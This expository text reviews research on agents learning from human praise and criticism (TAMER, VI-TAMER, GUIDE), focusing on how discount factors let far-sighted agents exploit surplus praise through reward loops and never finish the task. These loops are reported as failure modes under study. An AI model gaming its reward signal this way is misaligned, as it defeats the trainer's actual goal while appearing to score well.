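**Early praise for one action can stop the agent from trying a better one.** Suppose an agent reaches a junction where both a long and a short route lead to the goal. All estimates start at 0, and the agent happens to take the long route first. The trainer praises it because it leads to the goal. If α is 0.2, the estimate for the long route rises to 0.2 while the estimate for the short route stays at 0. The agent then takes the long route on every later visit, and each further press of the praise key strengthens this preference. The short route never earns praise because the agent never tries it.

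Knox and Stone saw little need for random exploration, because a good trainer criticizes an unwanted action until its estimate falls below another action's and the agent tries something else. In this example, one criticism straight after the first praise would be enough, because it lowers the estimate to −0.04. But the trainer must know that the short route exists and be willing to criticize a move that works. Merely withholding praise changes nothing. Trainers who compare a move with the agent's usual behaviour may not criticize the long route either, because it is now the usual behaviour. Knox and Stone accept that the agent needs some other way of exploring when the trainer does not know about some actions or cannot judge them.

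How quickly an agent gets stuck depends mostly on its design, including how it breaks ties and whether its actions share features. Nexi broke ties by repeating its last action, because frequent changes made it harder to match feedback to actions. At the start of training, it therefore picked an action at random and repeated it until the trainer reacted. When actions share features, feedback on some actions can move the predicted feedback for an untried action above or below 0.

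**The trainer has to teach every part of the task.** An agent that looks only at the next signal can't work backwards from a goal. Suppose the trainer in the corridor gives +1 when the agent reaches the goal and nothing otherwise, and the steps are slow enough for each press to apply to a single move. The estimate for stepping forward from cell 2 rises, but in cells 0 and 1 the estimates for both moves stay at 0, however often the agent succeeds. A farsighted agent would need only the reward at the goal. Knox, Stone and Breazeal describe this as a drawback of myopia, since the trainer must show which behaviour is correct in each context, although marking the outcome would be easier.

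If the model generalizes well, the trainer needs to give less feedback, because each comment applies to many similar situations. Teaching Nexi to go to the object took 27.3 minutes of active training, according to *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, and each of the four other behaviours took between 4.7 and 9.5 minutes. Knox was the only trainer, and by the time he taught those four he had the alarm, a better training strategy and an extra half-day of practice, so other people might need longer.

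The trainer must also be able to judge each action soon after it happens. Knox and Stone noted that TAMER might need changes for tasks where the trainer can't always see what the agent is doing or where the results take time to appear.

Ĥ predicts which action the trainer would approve of in each state, but it doesn't represent the purpose behind that approval. If someone moves the goal to the other end of the corridor, Ĥ still ranks the old direction higher in every cell, and the trainer has to reverse the ranking in each one. An agent that had a map and had learned where the goal was could plan a new route after being told of the change once.

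Well-chosen features can hide this weakness. Nexi could go to the object wherever the trainer put it because its features were the object's distance and angle from the robot, so moving the object only put Nexi in another state it had learned about. But neither feature represents obstacles, so the model would still predict praise for driving straight ahead if there were a wall between the robot and the object.

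## Why learning only from the next signal worked

Knox and Stone collected the discount factors of earlier systems that learned from human praise and criticism, and concluded that all of them, like TAMER, discounted future signals more steeply than is usual in reinforcement learning. Programmers who write reward functions rarely set γ below 0.9, but the teams working with human trainers had used values from 0 to 0.9, with one apparent exception. Nobody had pointed out this pattern. Knox and Stone had to ask the researchers for the discount factors of three of the systems.

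| System | Kind of task | γ |
|---|---|---|
| TAMER | episodic | 0 |
| Cobot, a software agent in a text-based social world | continuing | 0.7 |
| Sophie's Kitchen | episodic | 0.75 |
| Robot in a 2011 study of human guidance | continuing | 0.75 |
| Robot that learned from spoken feedback | episodic | 0.9 |
| Robot that learned from imitation and live feedback | continuing | 0.9 |
| Controller for a prosthesis that responds to muscle signals | continuing | 0.99 |

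These differences in γ have a large effect on how much later signals count. A signal 19 steps ahead keeps 0.4% of its weight at γ = 0.75, 14% at 0.9, and 83% at 0.99.

The prosthesis controller from the first section takes a step every 5 milliseconds, so it is much less farsighted than its γ suggests. An agent that decides every 800 milliseconds, as Knox and Stone's simulated robot did, would need a γ of about 0.2 to discount as steeply over the same time. The two systems at 0.9 are at the edge of the normal range, so the pattern depends mainly on the others. The pattern also reflects only what designers chose, and no one before Knox and Stone had tested how different discount factors affect learning from human signals.

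### A surplus of praise makes loops worth repeating

Knox and Stone suspected that farsighted agents would fall into positive circuits, like the dog that could earn more praise by walking round the garden than by going home. Most tasks allow such loops, because the agent only needs a state that it can stay in or return to. If the signals around a loop add up to more than zero and γ is 1, repeating the loop forever gives an infinite total reward. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the total is finite, however much the trainer praises the arrival. An agent that correctly maximizes the total will therefore never finish the task.

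Setting γ slightly below 1 makes the loop's value finite but still large. If a loop earns 0.5 per step on average and γ is 0.99, repeating it is worth about

0.5 + 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.99² × 0.5 + … = 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50

An agent standing next to the goal can step away and back repeatedly, earning +1 from the praise key on every second move. At γ = 0.99 this loop is worth about 50, so the trainer would have to press the key about 50 times for the last move to make finishing more attractive. The loop is worth about 5 at γ = 0.9 and less than 2 at γ = 0.7.

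Repeating a loop gives an agent a net gain in reward if the loop draws more praise than criticism, and people usually give more praise. In Sophie's Kitchen, 69.8% of the signals were positive. Knox and Stone looked at 27 people who had trained TAMER agents to play Tetris and 19 who had trained them on Mountain Car. For 45 of the 46 trainers, the positive signals added up to more than the negative ones, and for the remaining trainer the two sums were equal.

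Trainers tended to give more praise than criticism even when their agents performed poorly, so quick learning alone doesn't seem to explain the surplus of praise. In the first quarter of the Sophie's Kitchen sessions, when the robot was generally at its worst, 16 of the 18 players gave more positive signals than negative ones. Eight of the Tetris trainers had agents that cleared fewer than ten lines a game, many of them averaging less than one, and all eight trainers still gave more praise than criticism.

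Praising correct steps does not make loops rewarding if the trainer is equally strict about wrong ones. Suppose a trainer gives +1 for every step that brings the agent closer to the goal and −1 for every other step. On a grid, one move changes the distance to the goal by at most one cell, so an agent that returns to where it started must have taken at least one wrong step for every correct one. Its total reward for the loop therefore cannot exceed zero. The dog's loop had a positive total because two wrong steps through the garden undid four correct ones. A loop on a grid starts to earn a positive total when the trainer sometimes praises wrong moves, ignores them or criticizes them only mildly.

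### When the signal already includes the future

A trainer who looks ahead can cause the same problem. Suppose the trainer in the corridor rates each move by its action value under the best policy and adds 5 to turn the ratings into praise. In cell 2, stepping toward the goal earns −1 + 5 = 4 and stepping away earns −3 + 5 = 2. In cell 1, stepping toward the goal earns 3.

An agent with γ = 0 compares 4 with 2 in cell 2 and 3 with 1 in cell 1, and walks straight to the goal. An agent that adds up future signals has another option. It can step back from cell 2 to cell 1 and forward again, and each round trip pays 2 + 3 = 5. Starting from cell 2, repeating this forever is worth

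(2 + 3γ) / (1 − γ²)

while going to the goal is worth 4. The two are equal when γ is about 0.43, and above that value the agent never goes to the goal. At γ = 0.9 the loop is worth almost 25.

The constant of 5 does not change which move is better in any cell, so it makes no difference to an agent with γ = 0. To an agent that adds up signals, it is a payment for every extra step it takes before the episode ends. A less generous trainer would leave room for a more farsighted agent:

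| Constant added to the action values | Cell 2, toward | Cell 2, away | Cell 1, toward | Loop pays per round | Agent avoids the goal when γ is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | never |

With a constant of 2 or less, an agent that adds up the signals reaches the goal at any γ, so the loop in this corridor depends on how generous the trainer is. But adding up signals that already account for the future can also lead to a bad choice without a loop.

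Suppose an agent has to choose between two roads. The first has a toll of 4 at the entrance, and the second has a toll of 1 at the entrance and 2 halfway, for a total of 3. A trainer who looks ahead rates entering the first road −4 and entering the second −3, so an agent that considers only the next signal takes the second road, which is cheaper. At the halfway point, the trainer rates the next step 0 on the first road and −2 on the second. An agent that adds up the signals with γ = 1 gets −4 for the first road and −5 for the second, so it takes the first road, which is more expensive.

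The agent counted the toll of 2 twice, once in the trainer's rating at the entrance and again when it came due. More generally, if an agent adds up the action values along a route with γ = 1, the total includes the reward for the first step once, the reward for the second step twice, and so on. Adding up would be the right method if the trainer reported each toll only when the agent paid it. (Advantages can be added up without this error, as a later section explains.)

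When Knox and Stone introduced the 2009 version of TAMER, they described summing future signals as unnecessary computation, because the trainer's signals already define a policy. The corridor and the toll roads show that summing future signals can also make the agent behave worse.

### Mountain Car with fixed trainer models

Knox and Stone tested the effect of the discount factor γ in two experiments in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, and their 2014 article describes both in more detail. The first experiment reused recordings of the 19 people who had trained TAMER agents on Mountain Car. For each trainer, they fitted a model that predicted that person's signals and then stopped updating it. A new agent treated the model's predictions as reward and learned by trial and error for 4,000 episodes, looking up to three moves ahead. They repeated this with 15 discount factors between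 0 and 1. Each episode stopped after 400 steps if the car had not reached the top, so 400 steps was the worst possible result.

With γ = 1, for all 19 models, the agents trained on them had the worst possible result over the last 500 episodes. With γ = 0.99, this happened for 18 of the 19. Agents trained on the same models drove far better at low discount factors, so the models contained enough information to teach the task.

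The agents trained at γ = 1 failed at the task, but for every model they collected more predicted praise per episode than the agents trained at γ = 0. Knox and Stone watched five of the γ = 1 agents, and each one repeated roughly the same circuit until time ran out. The γ = 1 agents drove well at first. After a period that varied by model, their performance quickly fell to the minimum, as would happen if they had found a loop and stopped finishing.

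These results are most reliable at γ = 0 and γ = 1. At γ = 1, a policy that repeats a positive circuit is optimal for the learned signals, so a better learning algorithm would not have prevented the failure. Knox and Stone acknowledge that for values of γ between 0 and 1, a different algorithm might have found policies that collected more reward.

A bigger problem is that all 19 people had trained agents with γ = 0. Knox and Stone strongly suspect that trainers adapt to the agent they are training. If an agent responds to each signal immediately, its trainer will probably comment on each move. The same person might have given different signals to an agent that planned ahead, and a fixed model cannot show how those signals would have differed.

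### A grid world where trainers could adapt

In the second experiment, people trained the simulated robot to find water while it was already using the γ being tested. Knox and Stone recruited 50 people and randomly assigned them to agents with γ = 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. They excluded people who had given almost no feedback and sessions with errors, which left 42 trainers in groups of 10, 8, 10, 7 and 7. Each session ended when the robot had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps. Five perfect trips take 95 steps, so the limit allowed for a fair number of mistakes. Trainers whose robots performed in the top half earned 25% more.

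The agents used VI-TAMER, which learns to predict the trainer's signal as TAMER does but treats the prediction as a reward and plans ahead with a map of the grid. It revised its plan 40 times per move, so it could follow a policy close to optimal for whatever the trainer had taught it so far, and poor planning was unlikely to explain a failure. With γ = 0, VI-TAMER is effectively ordinary TAMER, except that these agents updated their model at every step and counted silence as zero.

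Performance fell as γ rose. The reported group sizes and significance tests imply that all 10 agents reached the water five times at γ = 0, compared with seven of eight at γ = 0.7, five of 10 at γ = 0.9 and one of seven at γ = 1. Knox and Stone used Fisher's exact test to compare the γ = 0 group with each of the others. If γ had no effect, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed would be 0.0006 for γ = 1, 0.03 for γ = 0.9 and 0.44 for γ = 0.7.

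These results are good evidence against high discount factors, but they do not show that 0 is better than 0.7. With only 18 people in that comparison, a moderate difference would have been hard to detect. In the original paper, Knox and Stone predicted that γ = 0 would generally perform best. The results fit the prediction in the later article, which is only that low values will do better.

Agents that received more praise tended to do worse, which is hard to explain unless praise can create loops. In each group, Knox and Stone could find a ratio of praise to criticism above which no agent ever reached the water and below which every agent reached it at least once. This threshold fell as γ rose, so a ratio that made an agent fail at γ = 0.99 might have done no harm at γ = 0.7. The table for the corridor has the same pattern.

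Once training was over, the researchers checked each trainer's learned signals for loops that would pay a positive total. They found at least one in 35 of the 42 cases, or 83.3%, and those agents would never have gone to the water if they had maximized the signals with γ = 1. Half of the trainers who gave more criticism than praise had also created a positive circuit. (Knox and Stone, in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, give 66.7% for the same experiment. That is the share of trainers who gave more praise than criticism, so they may have mixed up the two figures.)

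The seven trainers whose feedback contained no positive circuit had all trained agents with γ = 0.7 or higher, so all 10 trainers in the γ = 0 group created at least one. Yet all 10 of their agents learned the task and reached the water five times. The same feedback would have kept an agent with γ = 1 from ever finishing it.

### How far trainers adjusted

All the trainers in the γ = 0 group gave more praise than criticism. In the γ = 0.7 group, five of the eight gave more praise, two gave more criticism, and one gave equal amounts. Most trainers in the γ = 0.99 and γ = 1 groups gave more criticism. One trainer in the γ = 0.9 group wrote that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked.

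This seems to conflict with Ho and colleagues' experiments, in which trainers kept praising the intermediate steps even when the dog was exploiting the praise. But trainers can give a larger share of criticism without understanding what has gone wrong, because an agent that walks in circles makes more moves that deserve criticism. Knox and Stone suggest both that trainers responded to the agent and that high discount factors filtered out generous trainers, whose agents never reached the water. The link between γ and the balance of praise and criticism was stronger among trainers whose agents reached the water at least once (a correlation of −0.76) than among all trainers (−0.54), which fits the filtering explanation.

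The change was not enough. Only one of the seven agents with γ = 1 succeeded fully, although their trainers had seen how the agents behaved and had money at stake.

One simple way to train such an agent is to give only criticism, so that it ends the episode as soon as it can. Designers could build this in by subtracting a constant from each signal, but Knox and Stone reject the idea because it assumes that every way of ending an episode is good.

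Suppose the corridor had a pit next to cell 0 that also ended the episode, and the trainer rated moves by their action values without adding a constant. The ratings for walking from cell 0 to the goal would be −3, −2 and −1, which total −6. If the trainer rated stepping into the pit −5, an agent with γ = 1 would step into it, because −5 is higher than −6. An agent that compared the −5 with the −3 for the first step toward the goal would correctly choose the walk, whose true return is −3.

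### What the experiments can tell apart

Short-sighted learning may have succeeded for any of three reasons. The trainer's signals may already take the future into account, as TAMER's designers believed. Farsighted agents may fail because people praise too much. Or short-sighted learning may be easier, because with γ = 0 it reduces to supervised learning, which has better-developed tools than reinforcement learning, including methods for choosing a model and its features.

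Ease of learning cannot explain these results. The farsighted agents in the grid world had a map and enough computation to plan over all 30 cells, and the Mountain Car agents collected more predicted praise as they drove worse. Both groups failed at the task because they successfully pursued the wrong objective. Ease of learning could still matter in larger tasks, where an agent cannot plan over every state.

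The surplus of praise explains why farsighted agents failed, including the loops, the poor results of generous trainers, and why the same signals worked at one discount factor and not at another. It does not explain why agents with γ = 0 succeeded. They can succeed only if the trainer gives a higher signal to the better move in each state, and a surplus of praise does not ensure that.

Trainers who looked ahead would give signals that rank the moves correctly, but so would trainers who compared each move with the one they would have made. This comparison was easy in the grid experiment because trainers already knew the route. They could see the whole map and had steered the robot to the water three times before they started teaching. Knox and Stone write that people's descriptions of their own strategies support a simple rule, +1 for a move that follows the desired policy and −1 for any other.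 The success of the agents with γ = 0 is therefore consistent with foresight, but it isn't evidence that trainers were looking ahead rather than comparing moves with a route they knew.

A task like pole balancing would help to separate the surplus of praise from the other explanations. The episode ends when the pole falls, so an agent can collect more praise by keeping the pole up. If only the surplus of praise hurts farsighted agents, they should do well at this task. If they still did worse than agents with γ = 0, something else would have to be wrong, such as counting the future twice. TAMER agents with γ = 0 have learned pole balancing, Tetris and a simplified form of soccer, and Knox and Stone suspected that γ = 0 would be best in such tasks too. Their two experiments did not test this, because both tasks ended at a goal.

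The experiments also do not distinguish an overly generous trainer from one whose signals already account for the agent's future behavior, since either could keep the agent away from the goal. The two could be separated by making the task continuing, so that reaching the goal sends the agent back to the start, where it can keep receiving praise. Adding a constant to every signal then does not change the best policy, but any double counting of future behavior remains.

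## When agents planned further ahead on human feedback

Knox and Stone ran the grid experiment as a continuing task, in which the robot returned to the start whenever it reached the water and kept receiving feedback. In this setup, far-sighted agents learned the task about as well as short-sighted ones, and many could also handle changes that short-sighted agents could not. This worked only when the agent could plan over the whole grid.

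### Planning over every state

VI-TAMER runs two existing methods side by side. TAMER learns Ĥ(s, a), the model of the trainer's signal. Value iteration, a standard planning method, treats Ĥ as the reward and works out how much each state is worth. One sweep of value iteration visits every state and sets

V(s) ← maxₐ [ Ĥ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The agent then takes the action with the highest value inside the brackets. It needs P, a map of where each action leads, which the designers provide.

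TAMER alone learns nothing about cells 0 and 1 if the corridor trainer gives +1 only for reaching the goal. Value iteration with γ = 0.9, sweeping from cell 0 to cell 2, sets V to 1 in cell 2 on the first sweep, to 0.9 in cell 1 on the second and to 0.81 in cell 0 on the third. The agent can then choose the right direction from every cell, although the trainer gave feedback on only one.

In the grid experiments, a sweep over all 30 states ran every 20 milliseconds, or about 40 times in each 800-millisecond step. Each sweep carries information at least one cell further, and connected cells in a 30-cell grid are at most 29 moves apart, so information about a signal reached the whole grid within a single step. Knox and Stone estimated that the agent needed at most a few steps to adjust its behaviour to a change in the learned signals, so they could attribute failures to the objective rather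 than to weak planning.

### Why a fresh start removes the penalty for finishing

An agent in an episodic task gives up all future praise when it reaches the goal. In the continuing version, the agent returns to the start and can receive more praise, so reaching the goal has the value of being back at the start.

The difference shows up when a generous trainer adds a constant c to every signal. In a continuing task, this raises the value of every policy by c / (1 − γ), so the best policy stays the same. In an episodic task, a policy that finishes after n more steps gains only

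c (1 − γⁿ) / (1 − γ)

which grows with n. At γ = 0.99 and c = 1, the 19-step route to the water gains 17.4, and never finishing gains 100.

The dog that preferred its garden circuit would also behave differently if entering the house put it back at the start. At γ = 0.9, the circuit was worth 1.89p to the dog, and going into the house was worth p. With the return to the start, the dog could earn p on every step forever, which is worth 10p, so it would go into the house each time.

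Restarting the dog does not correct feedback that favours the wrong moves. A dog trained by someone who praised any step onto the path, as some trainers did, could still earn p on every step by pacing up and down, as much as it would get by going home repeatedly.

Knox and Stone also mention the option of giving the agent a positive reward forever after it finishes. They consider this arguably more biologically realistic, because an animal that finishes one activity can gain something from the next. The continuing version amounts to making that ongoing reward worth as much as a fresh start, so the designer does not have to choose its size.

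### Success at high discount factors

Knox and Stone recruited 25 people for each of the same five discount factors. After exclusions, 20 to 23 trainers remained in each group, and they again counted how many agents reached the water five times within 300 steps. Success was similar for all values of γ below 1 and highest at γ = 0.99, where 19 of 23 agents succeeded, compared with 12 of 23 at γ = 1. The difference between those two groups was marginally significant (p = 0.057), and no other pair of groups differed significantly. With groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, so it does not establish that γ makes no difference below 1.

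The comparison with the episodic version is clearer at the highest discount factors, where only one of seven agents had succeeded at γ = 1. Knox and Stone call the result at γ = 0.99 the first known success at non-myopic learning from human reward. They exclude the prosthesis controller because its time steps were so short.

Trainers who gave a larger share of praise no longer had worse agents. When the discount factor γ was 0.9 or below, better-performing agents received a larger share of praise, as one would expect if people praise good work. Among fully successful trainers with γ below 1, the balance of praise and criticism was not significantly related to γ.

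These results also bear on whether trainers' feedback already accounts for future reward. Suppose a trainer had rated each move by its action value, with a reward of −1 per step. Next to the water, a robot could step away (−3) and back (−2) forever, averaging −2.5 per step. Entering the water would return it to the start of a route whose ratings run from −19 to −1 and average −10. Even at γ = 0.7, the robot would keep stepping back and forth beside the water, and adding a constant to every rating would not change that. Since most far-sighted agents did enter the water, the trainers were probably not reporting action values on anything like this scale.

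Signals that mean "that is what I would have done" don't cause this problem, and neither do advantages measured against the best policy, because the correct route gets the highest available signal at every step. The surplus of praise is therefore the most likely cause of the far-sighted agents' failures in the episodic grid. Trainers may also have behaved differently in the new version because they were watching agents that did not avoid the goal.

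### What the agents knew besides the route

If γ is high, an agent can learn from a trainer's signals what to achieve as well as how to achieve it. Knox and Stone looked for this knowledge by changing the task in two ways for agents that had already succeeded at it.

They first started the robot in each of 10 cells off the shortest route, some of which it might never have visited, and gave it 100 steps to find the water. Agents trained at higher discount factors succeeded more often. At γ = 0.99, 18 of the 19 agents reached the water from all 10 cells.

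They also blocked the shortest route with an obstacle two cells below the water. The agents' reward models gave 0 for the two moves that used to lead into the blocked cell, because no trainer had commented on running into an obstacle there.

| Discount factor | Successfully trained agents | Found a way round the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.9 | not broken down here | 0 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 19 | 9 |
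| 1 | 12 | 1 |

Knox and Stone conclude that far-sighted agents learn about the goal itself. They note a confound in the test with unfamiliar starts, since agents with different discount factors may have had different amounts of experience in those cells. An agent that wandered more during training would have received more feedback off the route. The same confound could affect the obstacle test, since any way around the obstacle runs through cells off the route.

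There is another reason for caution. An agent can find a detour even if its trainer never conveyed anything about the goal. Suppose the trainer had given +1 for every step on the usual route and −1 for every other step, which describes only a policy. Pushing against the obstacle earns 0 forever. If each lap now has d criticized steps on the detour and 17 praised steps on what remains of the route, the detour is better than the obstacle when

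γᵈ (2 − γ¹⁷) > 1

An agent with γ = 0.99 will accept up to 14 criticized steps per lap, compared with five at γ = 0.9, one at γ = 0.7, and none at γ = 0. The far-sighted agent takes the detour through the water because it leads back to the praised part of the route, while the short-sighted one stays at the obstacle because a reward of 0 is better than immediate criticism.

The tests therefore give stronger support to the claim that far-sighted agents cope better with change than to the claim that trainers taught them a goal. Either way, a short-sighted agent had learned only the route. Knox and Stone do not say why the 10 agents at γ = 0.99 failed at the obstacle, but the trainers' signals may have made some loop on the near side more rewarding than the detour.

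When the feedback does describe a goal, an agent needs foresight to use it. Shah and colleagues tested learning agents on a 10-by-10 grid with several kinds of feedback. With plain immediate reward, Q-learning, which counts future rewards, solved the task, but TAMER struggled.

Knox and Stone also hoped an agent that understood the goal could find a better policy than its trainer had in mind. In their 2013 paper, they wrote that higher-level information leads agents to such policies, but in the longer 2014 article they wrote only that it has the potential to. The grid task could not have shown this, because the trainers had walked the route themselves before teaching.

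### When the agent can plan only near itself

A program can update each of 30 states 40 times in less than a second, but many realistic tasks have far too many states for that. Most reinforcement learning methods update mainly the states the agent visits or can soon reach, which Knox and Stone call local bias. To study it, they built aVI-TAMER, which learns the same model of the trainer's signals but plans by simulating 40-step walks from the agent's current cell. It chooses the walks with Upper Confidence Trees, a search method that divides its effort between promising moves and moves it has rarely tried.

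They compared aVI-TAMER with VI-TAMER in the continuing grid at γ = 0.99, with 19 and 22 trainers. VI-TAMER agents first reached the water after 93 steps on average (median 70), and aVI-TAMER agents after 272 (median 250). Significantly fewer aVI-TAMER agents reached the water 10 times.

VI-TAMER also did more computation, making 4,800 value updates per step against a median of 589. Knox and Stone doubt that this explains the gap. Each cell offers four moves, so four times as many updates would extend a full search by less than one move. They attribute the gap to where the updates were made.

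All values start at 0. Praise raises the values of cells near the agent, while distant cells that the planner has never updated stay at 0. Suppose the agent has found a loop that gives a reward of 0.5 per step, which is worth 50 at γ = 0.99. A cell ten steps away is worth at least 45 if the steps between earn nothing, because the agent could walk back to the loop. With full sweeps, the planner would compute this, so exploring would seem to give up little reward. A local planner that has not reached the cell still has it at 0, and every further round of the loop adds updates to the cells the planner already prefers.

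Mostly positive feedback keeps the agent in cells it has already visited, whereas mostly negative feedback would push the values of those cells below 0 and make unvisited cells more attractive. The trainer can't comment on cells near the water until the agent goes there, so the agent may have to reach the water before it can get the feedback that would lead it there.

Knox and Stone expect that the obvious remedy, starting with high estimates for untried moves, would make the agent explore so widely that it ignored its trainer for long periods. In their 2013 paper, they add that the learned signals keep changing, so resetting the values to high numbers at every step would erase what the agent had worked out, and the effect of setting them high only at the beginning would soon wear off. They leave open whether a milder version would work, such as starting from an estimate of the average signal.

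Making the task continuing did little for local planners overall. With aVI-TAMER, the 18 trainers in the episodic version got about the same results as the 19 in the continuing version. Good behaviour may have lasted longer in the continuing task, however. Among agents that completed an early trip in the minimum number of steps, four of 11 later relapsed in the continuing task, compared with seven of nine in the episodic one (p = 0.09).

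Results for the continuing version were more favourable in Mountain Car. Knox and Stone reused their fixed models of 19 trainers and a learning method that also favours nearby states, and sent the car back to the start whenever it reached the top. Agents did better than in the episodic version at every γ of 0.3 or more, and at γ = 0.99 they took 153 fewer steps per episode. But performance still fell steadily as γ rose above 0.7 and was especially poor above 0.9. The best agents, at γ = 0.7, beat those at γ = 0 by only 8.4 steps, a difference that was not significant. As in the episodic version, the models came from people who had trained agents with γ = 0.

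### Adding a pit

Constant criticism can drive an episodic, far-sighted agent to the goal only if reaching the goal is the quickest way to end the episode. Knox and Stone ruled this out by adding a black pit closer to the start than the water, which was the goal. Falling into the pit sent the robot back to the start.

They tested both planners in both versions at γ = 0.99, with 14 to 16 trainers per group. VI-TAMER did much better in the continuing task than in the episodic one, with significant differences on all three measures. Its lead over aVI-TAMER in the continuing task was less certain. VI-TAMER agents reached the first goal significantly faster, but the difference in how many reached the water 10 times was not significant.

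In the episodic task, significantly more agents reached the water 10 times with aVI-TAMER, the weaker planner, than with VI-TAMER. Knox and Stone suspect that aVI-TAMER was worse at finding the positive circuits that kept VI-TAMER agents away from the goal. If so, weaker planning may have helped its agents do the trainer's task because the objective they were maximizing was misleading. Knox and Stone had also predicted that the pit would widen the gap between the continuing and episodic versions, but it did not for aVI-TAMER.

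Their overall summary of far-sighted agents, based on the goal-only and pit tasks, is that success depended on both the planner and the version of the task:

| Version of the task | Agent plans over every state | Agent plans mostly nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Episodic | Works with few trainers | Works with some trainers |
| Continuing | Works with almost all trainers | Works with some trainers |

### What Knox and Stone recommended, and what came after

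Knox and Stone recommend that if a trainer might want to teach a task with a goal, the agent should either learn myopically or experience the task as continuing. They suggest myopic learning for practical applications, where local bias is probably unavoidable. For research they favour far-sighted learning, which they expect to bring the greatest long-term gains. They consider how to make far-sighted learning work in complex tasks a critical open question.

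*Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration* (Li, Gomez and colleagues, 2019) addressed local bias by adding a demonstration before training. The trainer first steered the agent from start to goal once. The agent inferred a reward function from that demonstration, used it as the starting point for its model of the trainer's signals, and then learned from praise and criticism as before. In the same 30-state grid, agents given a demonstration needed fewer steps to learn the best route at every γ tested. At γ = 0.9 and 0.99 they took three or four episodes, compared with five to eight without the demonstration.

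The only trainer was one of the researchers, and criticism made up 61% to 72% of the feedback to agents with a demonstration and 75% to 82% of the feedback to the others. Ordinary trainers give more praise than criticism, which was central to the difficulty Knox and Stone described, so the study did not test whether a demonstration overcomes that difficulty. Li and colleagues left testing with ordinary users and on larger tasks to future work.

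Researchers have since trained far-sighted agents on live human feedback in larger tasks, but with help from a programmed reward. In *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), 50 people rated agents continuously by moving a mouse over a scale. The agents learned from images to bowl, to find treasure in a maze and to catch a hiding opponent. GUIDE turned each rating into a reward, added it to the reward from the game, and passed the sum to a conventional reinforcement learning algorithm that counts future reward. Ten minutes of feedback raised the success rate by up to 30% compared with the same kind of learning without human feedback.

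The game's own reward supplied much of the objective that Knox and Stone wanted the agent to learn from the trainer's signals. In both maze tasks, the agent lost 1 for every step and gained 10 for success. Ratings ranged from −1 to 1, so if the program added the two at face value, no step short of success could earn more than 0, and the agent could not gain by going in loops, however generous the trainer was. The game's reward also identified the goal without the trainer's help. GUIDE therefore shows that human feedback can speed up a far-sighted learner that already has a sound objective. That is an easier problem than learning the objective from people.

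Ji and Chen (2025) used feedback from the same 50 people in *Pref-GUIDE*. They found that one person's ratings of similar behaviour varied widely and argued that trainers raise their standards during a session, for example by rewarding exploration early and penalizing it later. A far-sighted agent adds up signals from different moments, so drifting standards are an additional problem for it. *Pref-GUIDE* improves the agent's continued learning after the trainer leaves, and it beat GUIDE's original approach in their tests. But it keeps GUIDE's live phase unchanged, including the reward from the game.

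None of these systems learned a large task from live praise and criticism alone while planning far ahead. The question Knox and Stone posed in 2013 still appears to be open in 2026.

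## The same action, praised or criticized depending on the learner

A trainer's feedback can depend on the agent's earlier behavior as well as its latest step. TAMER and the methods that infer a trainer's target policy assume instead that a given step in a given situation earns the same feedback whether the agent is a beginner or an expert. MacGlashan and colleagues tested that assumption by having people rate the same step by their virtual dog after it had behaved in different ways.

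### One step after three kinds of behaviour

The researchers asked people on Mechanical Turk to train the dog to reach a yellow goal cell as fast as possible without crossing any green cells. They told the trainers that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed everyone examples of all three. A bad dog walked straight through the green cells. An alright dog moved left, then up, then to the goal, which avoided the green but took longer than necessary. A good dog took the shortest route that avoided the green.

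Each trainer watched three runs from the same starting cell and rated every step on the slider, which began at "Do Nothing" each time. The dog's moves were programmed, so the ratings had no effect on them. One group saw a bad dog in the first two runs, another saw an alright dog, and the third saw a good dog. In the last run, every group saw the dog take the alright route. The researchers compared the groups' ratings of the first step in that run, which should have matched if feedback depended only on the step.

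| Dog's behaviour in the first two runs | Mean rating (−50 to 50) | Median | Standard deviation | Test against zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 | Z = 1.71, p < 0.05 (one-sided) |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 | Z = −3.15, p < 0.01 (two-sided) |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 | Z = −2.33, p < 0.05 (one-sided) |

The last column reports Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, which check whether a group's ratings lean to one side of zero. Ratings also differed across the three groups (Kruskal-Wallis test, p < 0.01). In pairwise comparisons, the bad group differed from each of the others (p < 0.01 after correction for multiple tests), but the alright and good groups did not differ reliably from each other.

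The evidence that the groups differed is stronger than the evidence that the bad group praised the step. A Z of 1.71 gives a p-value of about 0.04 one-sided but about 0.09 two-sided. Some trainers in that group must also have criticized the step. If none had, a median of 24 would have made the mean at least 12, but the mean was 9.8.

The published version of MacGlashan and colleagues' paper calls the three groups improving, steady and degrading. Neither it nor the preprint gives the number of participants. A Z of −3.15 is possible only if at least 10 people in the alright group moved the slider off zero. The means, standard deviations and test results are consistent with roughly 15 to 20 people per group, so the experiment was probably small.

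The labels may have contributed to the effect. A trainer who has just heard a dog called "bad", and has seen what "alright" looks like, already has a ranking to apply. The experiment cannot separate the influence of the labels from that of the two runs, because every trainer had both.

### Feedback as a comparison with the agent's usual behaviour

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback resembles the advantage, A = Q − V. The value V depends on the agent's current policy, so the advantage of an action changes as the agent learns, even if the action and its consequences stay the same.

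Suppose the agent in the corridor picks its direction at random, going either way half the time. With a reward of −1 per step and no discounting, the values of the three cells must satisfy

V(0) = −1 + ½V(0) + ½V(1)

V(1) = −1 + ½V(0) + ½V(2)

V(2) = −1 + ½V(1)

The solution is V = −12, −10 and −6 for cells 0, 1 and 2. A random agent in cell 1 needs 10 more steps on average, although the goal is two steps away. Stepping toward the goal gives a reward of −1 and moves the agent to cell 2, so its action value is −7 and its advantage is +3. Stepping away has an action value of −13 and an advantage of −3. If the agent always walks toward the goal, V in cell 1 is −2, and the same step toward the goal has an advantage of 0. Three training strategies follow from this definition.

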